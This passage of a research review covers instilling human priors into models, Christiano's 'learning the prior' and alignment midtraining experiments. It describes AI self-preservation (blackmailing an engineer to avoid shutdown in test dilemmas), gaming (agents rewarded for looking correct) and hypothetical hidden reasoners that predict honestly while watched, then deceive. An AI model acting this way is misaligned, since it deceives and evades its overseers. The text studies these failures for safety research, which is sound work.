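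They chose the constrained model 47.7 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations differed more. Each additional unit of difference raised the odds by about 34 percent (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues regard this as first evidence that such feedback could work, but the evidence is weak because they had picked the pairs of models from the quarter with the largest differences, and only one clinician saw each patient.

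The doctors' rules could still be correct despite this result. A rule such as "a higher stage never improves survival" describes what would happen if the stage changed, so an explanation for one patient at one stage may look sensible even if the model breaks the rule elsewhere. Clinicians could state their preference when asked directly in a survey, but couldn't reliably express it by comparing outputs. Whether people can convey a preference therefore depends a great deal on how the developer asks.

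### Teaching vision models what people find similar

Much of what people know is harder to state than a rule about tumour stage. Most people would group a lizard with a dog rather than with a fern, but few could write down a general rule for such judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) presents AligNet, a method for transferring these judgements to vision models. *Nature* published the work in November 2025.

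Vision models turn each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures should get similar lists. The models handle close relatives such as dog breeds well but often fail to capture broad categories. One model gave lizards similar lists to some plants and fruits because their colour, texture or background was similar.

The human data came from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. The existing THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people but covers only 1,854 pictures. AligNet extends these judgments to many more pictures in three steps.

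The researchers first adjust a large vision model, the *teacher*, to imitate the human choices. They leave the network alone and learn a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the list of numbers for a picture. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed lists, and the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

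$$q(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the dog and the lizard have similarity 2, the lizard and the fern 1, and the dog and the fern 0, the fern is the odd one out with probability 0.67, the dog with 0.24 and the lizard with 0.09. The researchers fit W and b to estimates of how divided people would be over each triplet, so the teacher learns people's uncertainty as well as their choices. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44 to 62 percent, where the maximum for any model is about 67 percent because people disagree with one another.

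The researchers then use the teacher to judge ten million triplets from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Each triplet has two pictures from one cluster of similar images and one from another. Finally, the researchers train other vision models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The intermediate teacher was necessary. When the researchers trained students directly on the human choices, the students nearly always became worse at recognizing ImageNet pictures from one example per category. Even millions of judgements covered too few pictures, so the students overfitted.

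Students that went through the full procedure generalized better in most tests. In one-shot classification, where a model sees one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every student improved on a set of tests that involve tasks such as learning "dog" from some breeds and recognizing others. In the main comparison, every student also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people recognize but models tend to get wrong.

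Adding human judgements about which objects belong together made SigLIP, a strong model trained on pictures with their captions, slightly worse at recognizing drawings, sculptures, and blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. Such judgements can't help much when the difficulty is blur. A prior also adds less to a model that already has most of the knowledge the prior contains. SigLIP2, a newer version that started from a higher level, gained almost nothing, or lost a little, on tests with unusual pictures.

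The gains may also come from the teacher's knowledge rather than from people. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the process with a teacher that had never seen the human choices. Its students still achieved most of the improvement in one-shot classification. The human judgements added a small but consistent gain, so the main result of 32 out of 40 mostly reflects the teacher and the training method.

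Human knowledge contributed much more when models were tested on agreement with people. The researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 participants. The table shows how often models agreed with the majority on triplets from three different categories. Guessing would match the majority 33 percent of the time.

| Student, and what it originally learned from | Before | Teacher without human choices | Teacher with human choices |
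|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled pictures) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP (matching captions) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 (pictures only) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

An individual participant agreed with the majority of the others about 62 percent of the time, less often than these models did after the full procedure. This is good evidence that people can convey a preference they can't put into words, and that the learner applies it to new pictures. The human data made the models' judgements much more human-like but only slightly more accurate, which shows that the two qualities are different.

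AligNet conveys an average preference. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. When the three appear together with a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the dog and cart pictures contain animals. A model that took such context into account predicted people's choices up to 15 percent more accurately, and the improvement also appeared in models that had been aligned with AligNet. The rule that people favour may therefore vary between people and contexts.

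### Descriptions that carry human abstractions

An earlier experiment tried to separate the effect of human abstractions from that of extra information alone. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), small neural networks played a game on a board of sixteen covered squares, some red and some white. A player starts with one red square showing and has to find the other red squares while uncovering as few white ones as possible, which requires guessing the pattern well.

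Kumar and colleagues got the patterns from people. Participants saw a board with one square hidden and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the board with that guess filled in and a different square hidden. After many rounds, the boards reflected what people expect patterns to look like. For comparison, the researchers trained a network to predict hidden squares on these boards and used it to generate new ones. The network's boards had similar statistics, such as the number of red squares, but fewer recognizable shapes.

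People did better on the human-made boards, but an agent trained only to play did better on the machine-made ones, even though all its practice had been on human-made boards. The agent had evidently learned something other than what people see in those boards.

The researchers then also trained agents to predict a numerical summary of a written description of the board. For some agents, people wrote the descriptions, using ideas such as lines, letters and "U shape". For others, a computer generated descriptions that listed the row and column of every red square. Those lists specified the board completely but contained no human abstractions.

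Agents trained with human descriptions did better on the human-made boards and worse on the machine-made ones than agents trained only to play, so they had the same strengths and weaknesses as people. With the lists, agents improved on both kinds and still did better on the machine-made boards. Short computer programs that drew the boards gave a similar result. Programs that could reuse patterns found earlier produced the human-like difference, but with programs built only from basic steps, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The abstractions therefore mattered even when they weren't in words.

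The agent did worse on machine-made boards because the prior led it to expect human patterns, which those boards lacked. This loss is acceptable if the system will only face tasks that people designed, but patterns in nature need not be ones that people find simple. The experiment also favoured human descriptions to some extent, since people's expectations had generated the boards on which those descriptions helped.

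### From better concepts to the right aim

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in what a system pursues. The cancer model predicts survival and the vision models sort pictures, so neither has goals in the sense that a game agent does. Kumar and colleagues' agents did act, but their goal was always to find the red squares, and the descriptions changed only the agents' expectations about where the squares were. These studies show that people can influence how a system generalizes its concepts, but not that they can determine what it pursues.

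A system that can't tell a coin from the end of a level can't pursue the coin in particular, so better concepts may be necessary for the right aim. They aren't sufficient, because an agent could recognize every coin and still run past them if training had taught it to value the right-hand wall. Some attempts to influence the aim itself describe the task to the agent in words, an approach that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions. Others use a language model's feedback during training, as in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024).

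Agents built on language models pose a harder problem than the coin game. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), feedback may reward these agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task. In the coin game, the intended goal and the stand-in earned equal reward, but whenever an evaluator mistakes a convincing answer for a correct one, appearing correct earns more than completing the task, so training steers the agent away from the intended goal.

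Biased feedback could then outweigh even a strong prior. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "be correct" over "look correct", and each judgement by an evaluator raises the odds of "look correct" by 1 percent. After about 700 judgements, the odds are even. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why a prior that can decide between two rules when the data fit both equally well may not be enough when the feedback slightly but consistently favours one. Checking each step of an agent's reasoning might reduce that bias, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for such checks comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

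None of the three main studies tested whether a learner keeps a human prior when later training could erase it. Vallon and colleagues' constraints could not be broken. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze their student models before testing them on new categories and trained only a simple classifier on top, so the new training could not erase what the models had learned from human choices. Kumar and colleagues' agents kept learning from the descriptions for as long as they learned from reward. The premise that the learner keeps the preference has therefore passed only easy tests. A harder test would instil the preference first and then train on data that leave the answer open or favour the wrong one. Researchers can do this with midtraining, an extra stage in which a language model learns from selected documents before its developers train its behaviour.

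## Training a model to imitate human judgements of plausibility

When people give a neural network constraints or similarity judgements, they change its inductive bias, but the network's own bias still determines whatever they left open. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposes a more thorough remedy, in which people judge how plausible each possible explanation of the data is and neural networks only imitate those judgements.

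Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the prior implicit in deep learning "somewhat strange". Among the many networks that fit the data, training may produce the one with the smallest weights or the one easiest to find. Neither is likely to match what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data. The network may therefore need more data than it should and may generalize in ways nobody wants, which Christiano considers a safety problem.

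### Why a poor prior could be dangerous

The argument is easiest to follow for Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. This prior is *universal*, meaning that for any computable prior there is a constant c above zero such that the universal prior gives every data sequence at least c times the probability that the computable prior gives it. So the universal prior rules out nothing computable, and enough data will correct for poor initial weights.

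With limited data, though, the prior matters, and "pick a random program" is a crude one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that Solomonoff induction, which uses this prior, has no bias towards worlds that contain a predictor, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. An intelligent reasoner could improve on the prior by taking this into account.

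Such a reasoner can be part of a program. Suppose the shortest direct description of some data takes 1,000 bits. Another program uses 300 bits to describe a reasoner and only 500 more to describe the data, because the reasoner's prior makes such data less surprising. This program is 800 bits long, so it has 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct description. The learner's predictions would then come almost entirely from the reasoner.

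The reasoner may also have aims of its own. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the predictions. Such an agent might predict accurately while people are checking, then give false predictions that serve its aims once they stop.

The steps about reasoners are theoretical, and people who have studied them disagree. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so a reasoner inside a program could not use it or simulate anyone else using it. This leaves it unclear how the reasoner would learn which predictions to influence. Wyeth gives the argument some credence but has many reservations. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Christiano is himself unsure how serious the problem is in practice.

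A more practical version concerns questions whose answers people can't check. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later critical exposition, training could produce either a network that answers such questions accurately or one that gives whatever answer would look best to its trainers. Christiano argues that the second network may be much simpler, because it deals only with things that people can verify. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, adds in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that mistakes in the training data also favour the second network, because it will reproduce them.

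The agents that ran past the coin are good evidence that a network's bias can select the wrong rule. An agent can fail this way even if it has no model of its trainers, so these failures are not evidence for a hidden reasoner.

### Choosing a guide to huskies

Christiano's remedy is called *learning the prior* or *imitative generalization*. In Barnes's example of it, workers must label pictures of dogs by breed, but they know only about dogs in general and have no books on breeds. They have one labelled set, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. The new set, D*, includes some huskies on grass. The rules "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow in it" fit D equally well, so a network trained on D might learn either.

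In imitative generalization, a program instead searches for the best text, z, of instructions for labelling. People judge how plausible z is before seeing any labels, and how probable each label in D would be if z were true. The program chooses

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

where P_H is a probability judged by a human, x is a picture and y its label. This is Bayes' rule with a human prior and a human likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the rescaling factor drops out because it is the same for every text.

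Suppose D has 100 pictures, with snow in all the husky pictures and in no others. People give each correct label a probability of 0.95 whether they use the wolf-like description or the snow rule, so the labels contribute 100 × ln 0.95, or −5.1, to both scores. But people give the wolf-like description a prior probability of 1 in 100, and the snow rule 1 in 100,000.

| Text | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
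|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Lots of snow | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |

The wolf-like description wins by 6.9, which is the logarithm of 1,000 and comes entirely from the prior.

A small but consistent difference in fit could outweigh this prior, as biased feedback could. Snow is easy to see, so people using the snow rule might give the correct labels a probability of 0.97, and the snow rule would then become the more probable rule after 332 pictures. But if D also had one husky on grass, and the snow rule gave its label a probability of 0.03, that picture would cancel the snow rule's advantage from about 166 others.

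Once the program has chosen z*, people use it to label a sample of the new pictures. If z* describes a wolf-like dog, they can recognize a husky on grass. A network learns to imitate their labels, then labels the remaining pictures.

Choosing one best text could hide uncertainty about the others. Christiano therefore wants z to express a full posterior. For example, a text about an epidemic could state that each patient infects between 2 and 3 people on average, with every value in that range equally likely. The prior term would then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far these beliefs are from the human's prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that concrete accounts of the method nevertheless seem to select a single most probable text.

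### Keeping each network on familiar cases

People can't judge every combination of text and picture, so networks learn to imitate human judgements. One network predicts how plausible people would find a text, and another predicts how they would label a picture if they believed that text. As the search reaches new texts, people judge a sample of them and the networks train again. The network that labels D* learns from human labels on pictures drawn at random from D*.

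Each network therefore works on cases like those it was trained on. People use z* to generalise from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, so the result depends on human ideas of what defines a breed.

Random sampling protects average performance but does not prevent rare disasters. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a network that trains on N answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. If N is 1,000, the network has about a 90 percent chance of giving no catastrophic answer during training, and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards.

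Christiano accepts this point and thinks rare failures need a separate remedy. But without human judgements on the new cases, trainers couldn't look for bad answers, because they wouldn't know which answers were good. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that new cases are never drawn from exactly the same source as training cases. For instance, a network that could keep track of time might learn when training had ended.

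### Judging a text as long as a library

For dog breeds, people could look through the labelled pictures and write their own guide, but Christiano has in mind datasets too large for anyone to learn from directly. Barnes gives the example of two AI systems debating whether a physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy or with forces. Each system bases its view on many past problems, too many for a human judge to go through. If z summarized the lessons of those problems, the judge could look up the answer.

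Such a z might contain as much text as a library. Christiano suggests that people could use it with the help of AI systems that debate what it implies and quote only the relevant passages. But the method also needs a prior probability for the whole text, which is much harder to judge than the probability of a single passage.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* takes this to be the probability that every statement in z is true. This probability can be tiny even if each statement is almost certain. A thousand independent statements that are each 99 percent certain have only a 0.004 percent chance of all being true. The search only has to compare texts, so the small number is not a problem in itself, and Christiano notes that people may find it easier to say how much more plausible one text is than another. But they would still need to know how the statements depend on one another.

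Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), explains why imitating human judgements of plausibility is difficult. Four slightly different sentences might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog similar to a wolf, while a fifth says that tomatoes are red. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four husky sentences are true is also about 0.9, since they make the same claim. Including the tomato sentence lowers this to about 0.8. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59. A language model could also produce a long series of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences would be closely related and the two ends unrelated, with no natural place to divide the series.

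Irving hopes that people could work out the probability of z from judgements about small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't possible in general. The table gives a similar example with two sets of three statements about one roll.

| Statements | Each one true | Any two true | All three true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
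| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who judged the statements only one at a time and in pairs could not tell these sets apart, although the statements in the second set can never all be true. A dishonest debater could exploit this to defend a text that cannot be true.

In a discussion with Irving in the same post, Rohin Shah suggests that an ordinary debate could find the probability. If one AI system puts it at 10⁻³⁰ and another at 10⁻²⁴, they can split z in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. The judge must then decide how likely that sentence is, given everything else in z. Irving doesn't know what a debate about that would look like, or whether a person could follow it.

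Irving also replies that an approximation could be good enough if researchers understood how it fails and left a safety margin, but is still unsure whether the whole method works. Irving expects that people will struggle to give calibrated probabilities even for single statements, and most of the experts in Cooke's studies failed a calibration test.

A search through millions of texts will tend to find the ones whose plausibility people overestimate. Human errors may therefore do more damage here than in ordinary elicitation, where no search selects for them. This may weaken one possible defence of the method, that people's priors need only be better than the network's.

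### Knowledge that doesn't fit into words

Some knowledge may be impossible to write down in a usable form. Barnes gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing down everything it has learned would be extremely inefficient, and people would not understand the result.

A very short text could avoid this problem by telling people to copy the output of a large neural network. The text would fit the training labels perfectly, but people would again be trusting the network on new cases. Human judges would have to give this text a low prior. Barnes would like texts that reveal more of the network's structure to score higher, but doesn't know how to ensure this.

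Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The program would adjust the network and the notes together, and people would judge whether the combination made sense. They could reject a husky detector that looked only for snow and ignored fur and ears. Mistaken notes should also lead to wrong labels. If the part described as a pointy-ear detector detected boats, people who relied on it would mislabel dogs.

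This check would miss some errors, because a wrong description can still produce correct outputs, as with the driving program that confused pedestrians with red lights. If the notes described the snow detector as a husky detector, people would still label every picture in D correctly. They would have to understand how the detector works to catch the mistake.

In a later comment on *Learning the prior*, Christiano expects that z would have to look a lot like a neural network's weights to be as useful as the network, and Irving also thinks this likely. If they are right, the method depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Barnes said in 2021 that no version yet seemed likely to work in practice, though she thought the direction was right.

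### Searching without finding a hidden reasoner

The method also needs a way to find good texts. When developers train a network, they can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect its errors, but they can't change a sentence by a tiny amount in the same way. Christiano acknowledges that finding z may be much harder than training a network directly, in which case developers would have little reason to use the method.

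One remedy is for people to propose and revise texts, so that a model can learn to imitate their proposals. The program would then search among texts this model can produce. Christiano also points out that the network predicting people's labels needs to be accurate only for texts similar to the current z, which may make it easier to train.

The search could bring back the danger the method was meant to remove. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that if ordinary training favours a hidden reasoner, that reasoner could influence the choice of z and make it look safe to the people checking it. Replying to a related comment, Christiano says that z's only function is to help people make predictions, so it should remain readable. This is a real restriction if people read z themselves, but it gives less protection if they rely on AI systems to explain z, because those systems might contain such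 a reasoner too.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the method doesn't seem to do much about hidden aims. A network might imitate people only because doing so helps it gain power.

### Learning a prior from people's answers

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tested some of the same ideas on a small scale, using a model with hypotheses written in English and a prior learned from people. In one test, the data came from eight people who had seen a few numbers from a hidden set and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it.

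A language model proposes descriptions of the set, such as "powers of two", and translates them into code that lists the members from 1 to 100. The model then weighs the descriptions by Bayes' rule, assuming the examples are mostly random draws from the set.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are seven powers of two up to 100 and fifty even numbers, so the examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. But "powers of two except 32" has only six members and fits about 1.9 times better than "powers of two", so the learner needs a good prior to reject it.

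Ellis adjusted the prior until the model's predictions matched people's ratings of the numbers, without asking people to rate the descriptions. Ellis then tested the adjusted prior on ratings left out of the fitting. With 50 to 100 proposed descriptions, it matched people very closely. An unadjusted language model's prior gave only a decent match.

Ellis also used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 rules about coloured shapes. The model explained 81 percent of the variation in their answers. Its accuracy was within 3 percent of theirs and higher than that of GPT-4 without the Bayesian method. Adjusting the prior was critical in this test.

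The adjusted prior also correctly predicted that people would quickly learn two new rules, one selecting the shapes with the most common colour and the other those with the least common. For the least common colour, the model needed four batches of examples and people needed three.

The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. In one case the correct rule selected a shape if it was blue and the largest of all the shapes, but both the model and people seemed to learn "the largest blue one". When Ellis adjusted the prior for accuracy instead, the model did slightly better than people but predicted their answers less well.

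These results make two of the objections to Christiano's method less serious for simple concepts. A language model can find good short texts quickly, and researchers can learn a prior without asking people to assign probabilities to texts. But each of Ellis's hypotheses fits in a phrase, and the model handles only symbols, not photographs. So the experiments don't show whether people could judge a text as long as a library, or whether the method would prevent mistakes like the snow rule in a picture classifier.

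*LaMPP* (2023) takes its prior from a language model instead of human judges. It combines the language model's scores for how plausible different labels are with a separate model of the observations. This saves human effort, and a language model would probably rate a husky standing on grass as plausible. But on questions that people can't check, the answer would again depend on a neural network's own prior.

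## Written principles as priors for language models

Christiano's method searches for a text that people find plausible. Developers can also write the text themselves and train a language model on it. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text (*pretraining*), and developers later *fine-tune* it using examples of the behaviour they want or rewards for it. In *alignment midtraining*, a stage between the two, the model learns to predict documents that state principles and the reasons for them. Developers hope the model will then use those principles to interpret ambiguous examples during fine-tuning.

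Li and colleagues (2026) proposed one version of midtraining in *Model Spec Midtraining* and illustrated it with an experiment on a preference for cream cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment as closely as they could in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. One copy of a model learned from documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another from documents that linked it to America. Both copies then learned from the same examples of an assistant that prefers cream cheese. If midtraining works, the first copy should come to favour affordable things in general, and the second should become more pro-American.

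### Where the comparison with a Bayesian prior holds

Affordability and patriotism explain the cheese examples equally well, so a Bayesian learner would use its prior to choose between them. Midtraining can act as a prior by making one of them more plausible. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *alignment prior* for the range of good and bad behaviours that a model, before any fine-tuning, draws on when it plays a role such as an AI assistant.

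But documents that praise America might make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues trained models with and without the documents and with and without the examples, then computed

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. A positive result means that documents and examples together do more than their separate effects would add up to. With six models and two values, seven of the twelve results were positive, one of them only marginally, and the other five could easily have been chance. So documents can change what a model learns from examples, but not reliably.

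Midtraining also differs from a Bayesian prior. Developers write prose instead of stating probabilities, and they can't know in advance what odds the model will give each explanation. There is also no guaranteed rule for how later examples will change those odds. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, but order matters for language models. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents in the last 1 percent of training before fine-tuning changed a model's answers more than spreading ten times as many documents over all of that training.

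### How much the documents changed

Li and colleagues also used fictional dilemmas to test the effect of midtraining. In these dilemmas, an AI system could gain something by harming people, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, misbehaved in 68 percent of cases. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced this to 48 percent, and midtraining followed by the same fine-tuning reduced it to 5 percent. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got almost the same figures.

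Tice and colleagues started earlier, with pretraining. They trained four models from scratch on 500 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems chose between a good action and a tempting bad one and explanations were given for rejecting the alternative. The researchers then had each model choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one.

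| Text about AI in training | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI chooses badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI chooses well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover and persisted after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models identically and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. These models were small, though, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

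In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, and then trained the model on mathematical and coding problems. Documents about good AI systems still helped on the two-option questions, but less. In realistic conversations, documents about good and bad AI systems mostly had similar effects, and both kinds did at least as well as no documents. In tasks where the model acted on its own, neither kind made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work mainly by making alignment more salient to the model. If so, part of the effect depends little on which behaviour the documents recommend.

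Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which combined stories about admirable AI systems with documents about the company's constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should behave. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

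The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results don't conflict. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic's later training encouraged the same behaviour as its documents. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles and demonstrations work best together. Their experiments with demonstrations also suggest that reasons matter. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, but the rate fell to about 3 percent when the responses included more reasoning about ethics.

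### A stress test with conflicting examples

Real training data contain mistakes, so developers need to know whether principles taught in midtraining persist despite a few bad examples. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year. Another described clerks who maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained a control model on unrelated text.

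The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these examples, or 2 percent, with ones that revealed a motive. Finally, they tested the models on assignments where the charter and profit favoured different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, chose the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

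| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

In the first column, where the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined how the model behaved, as a prior should. But 164 examples favouring profit, about 45,000 tokens, overrode 190 million tokens about the charter. (The paper elsewhere puts the conflicting examples at 80,000 or 180,000 tokens, but the documents were still over a thousand times longer.) Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised the 13 percent only to 17 percent.

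A Bayesian learner would probably have switched to the profit rule too, even with a strong prior for the charter. Suppose that, in each conflicting example, the profit rule gives the chosen crew a probability of 0.95 and the charter gives it 0.05. Each example then favours the profit rule by 19 to 1, and eight of them outweigh prior odds of ten billion to one against it. To dismiss all 164 as mistakes, the learner would have to start with the belief that its trainers tend to err in favour of the cheapest crew. The result is therefore compatible with midtraining creating a strong prior, though it is still bad news for developers who hoped that stated principles would protect a model from flawed examples.

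Midtraining gave more protection in Li and colleagues' blackmail-type dilemmas. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples in this setting, misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 percent in the midtrained Qwen2.5 model and from 44 to 65 percent without midtraining. When they reversed 20 percent, the midtrained model misbehaved about as often as it had before any alignment training.

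Developers might not notice such a change by talking to the model. In the voyage experiment, the model given the 164 examples differed from the one without them only when assigning a crew. Their answers were equally accurate about the charter and about as likely to favor following rules over making a profit.

### What else midtraining needed

The smallest model in the stress test, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect from midtraining at any dose. About half of the midtraining documents worked through particular assignments, and the rest only discussed the rules. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the full set raised charter-following from 22 to 65 percent after ambiguous fine-tuning, while the same amount of text without worked assignments raised it only to 37 percent. Some of the apparent learning from principles was therefore learning from demonstrations in the documents.

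Midtraining was also weak at teaching rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter, but the choices in them depended on only five of the rules. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53 percent of the time with midtraining and 19 percent without. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. In a second setting, models learned an invented programming language, "Python 4", from documents. Fine-tuning them on some of its rules made them follow the others less often than before.

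The training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on worked answers for the same ambiguous task, the charter documents gave an advantage of only 8 percentage points over the control. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the comparison with Bayesian inference fails here too.

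Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in their study. Even so, their results fit those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Midtraining helps most when later training is consistent with it, and it does much less to make up for missing or mistaken examples.

### Removing a concept from the model

Besides using midtraining to promote an explanation they want, developers can try to block one they don't. For example, language models fine-tuned to write insecure code may become malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Developers may want a model to learn the task in the data without becoming malicious.

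*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If h is a list and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for malice, the program replaces h during fine-tuning with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

This removes the part of h that lies along v, so training can't use that direction to fit the examples.

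*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that penalizes the network for strengthening chosen features, rather than deleting those features. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent across six kinds of training data without making the model worse at its task. When fine-tuning went on long enough, however, the misalignment returned, apparently because the network had begun to use other features or layers. Blocking some features therefore doesn't stop the network from learning the same explanation through others.

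### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions that accompany the training examples, without directly modifying the network. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learns both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

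The method is nearly the reverse of midtraining because it deliberately makes the training examples ambiguous. Without the instruction, only the rule "answer in Spanish" predicts the examples. Adding the instruction makes "answer in Spanish when told to" predict them equally well, so training is less likely to replace the model's existing habit of answering in English. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. The instruction has to describe the trait. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three training datasets, but an irrelevant instruction had no such effect.

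However, Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts could still bring out the misbehaviour, even "You write secure code." *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a small experiment in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when used again.

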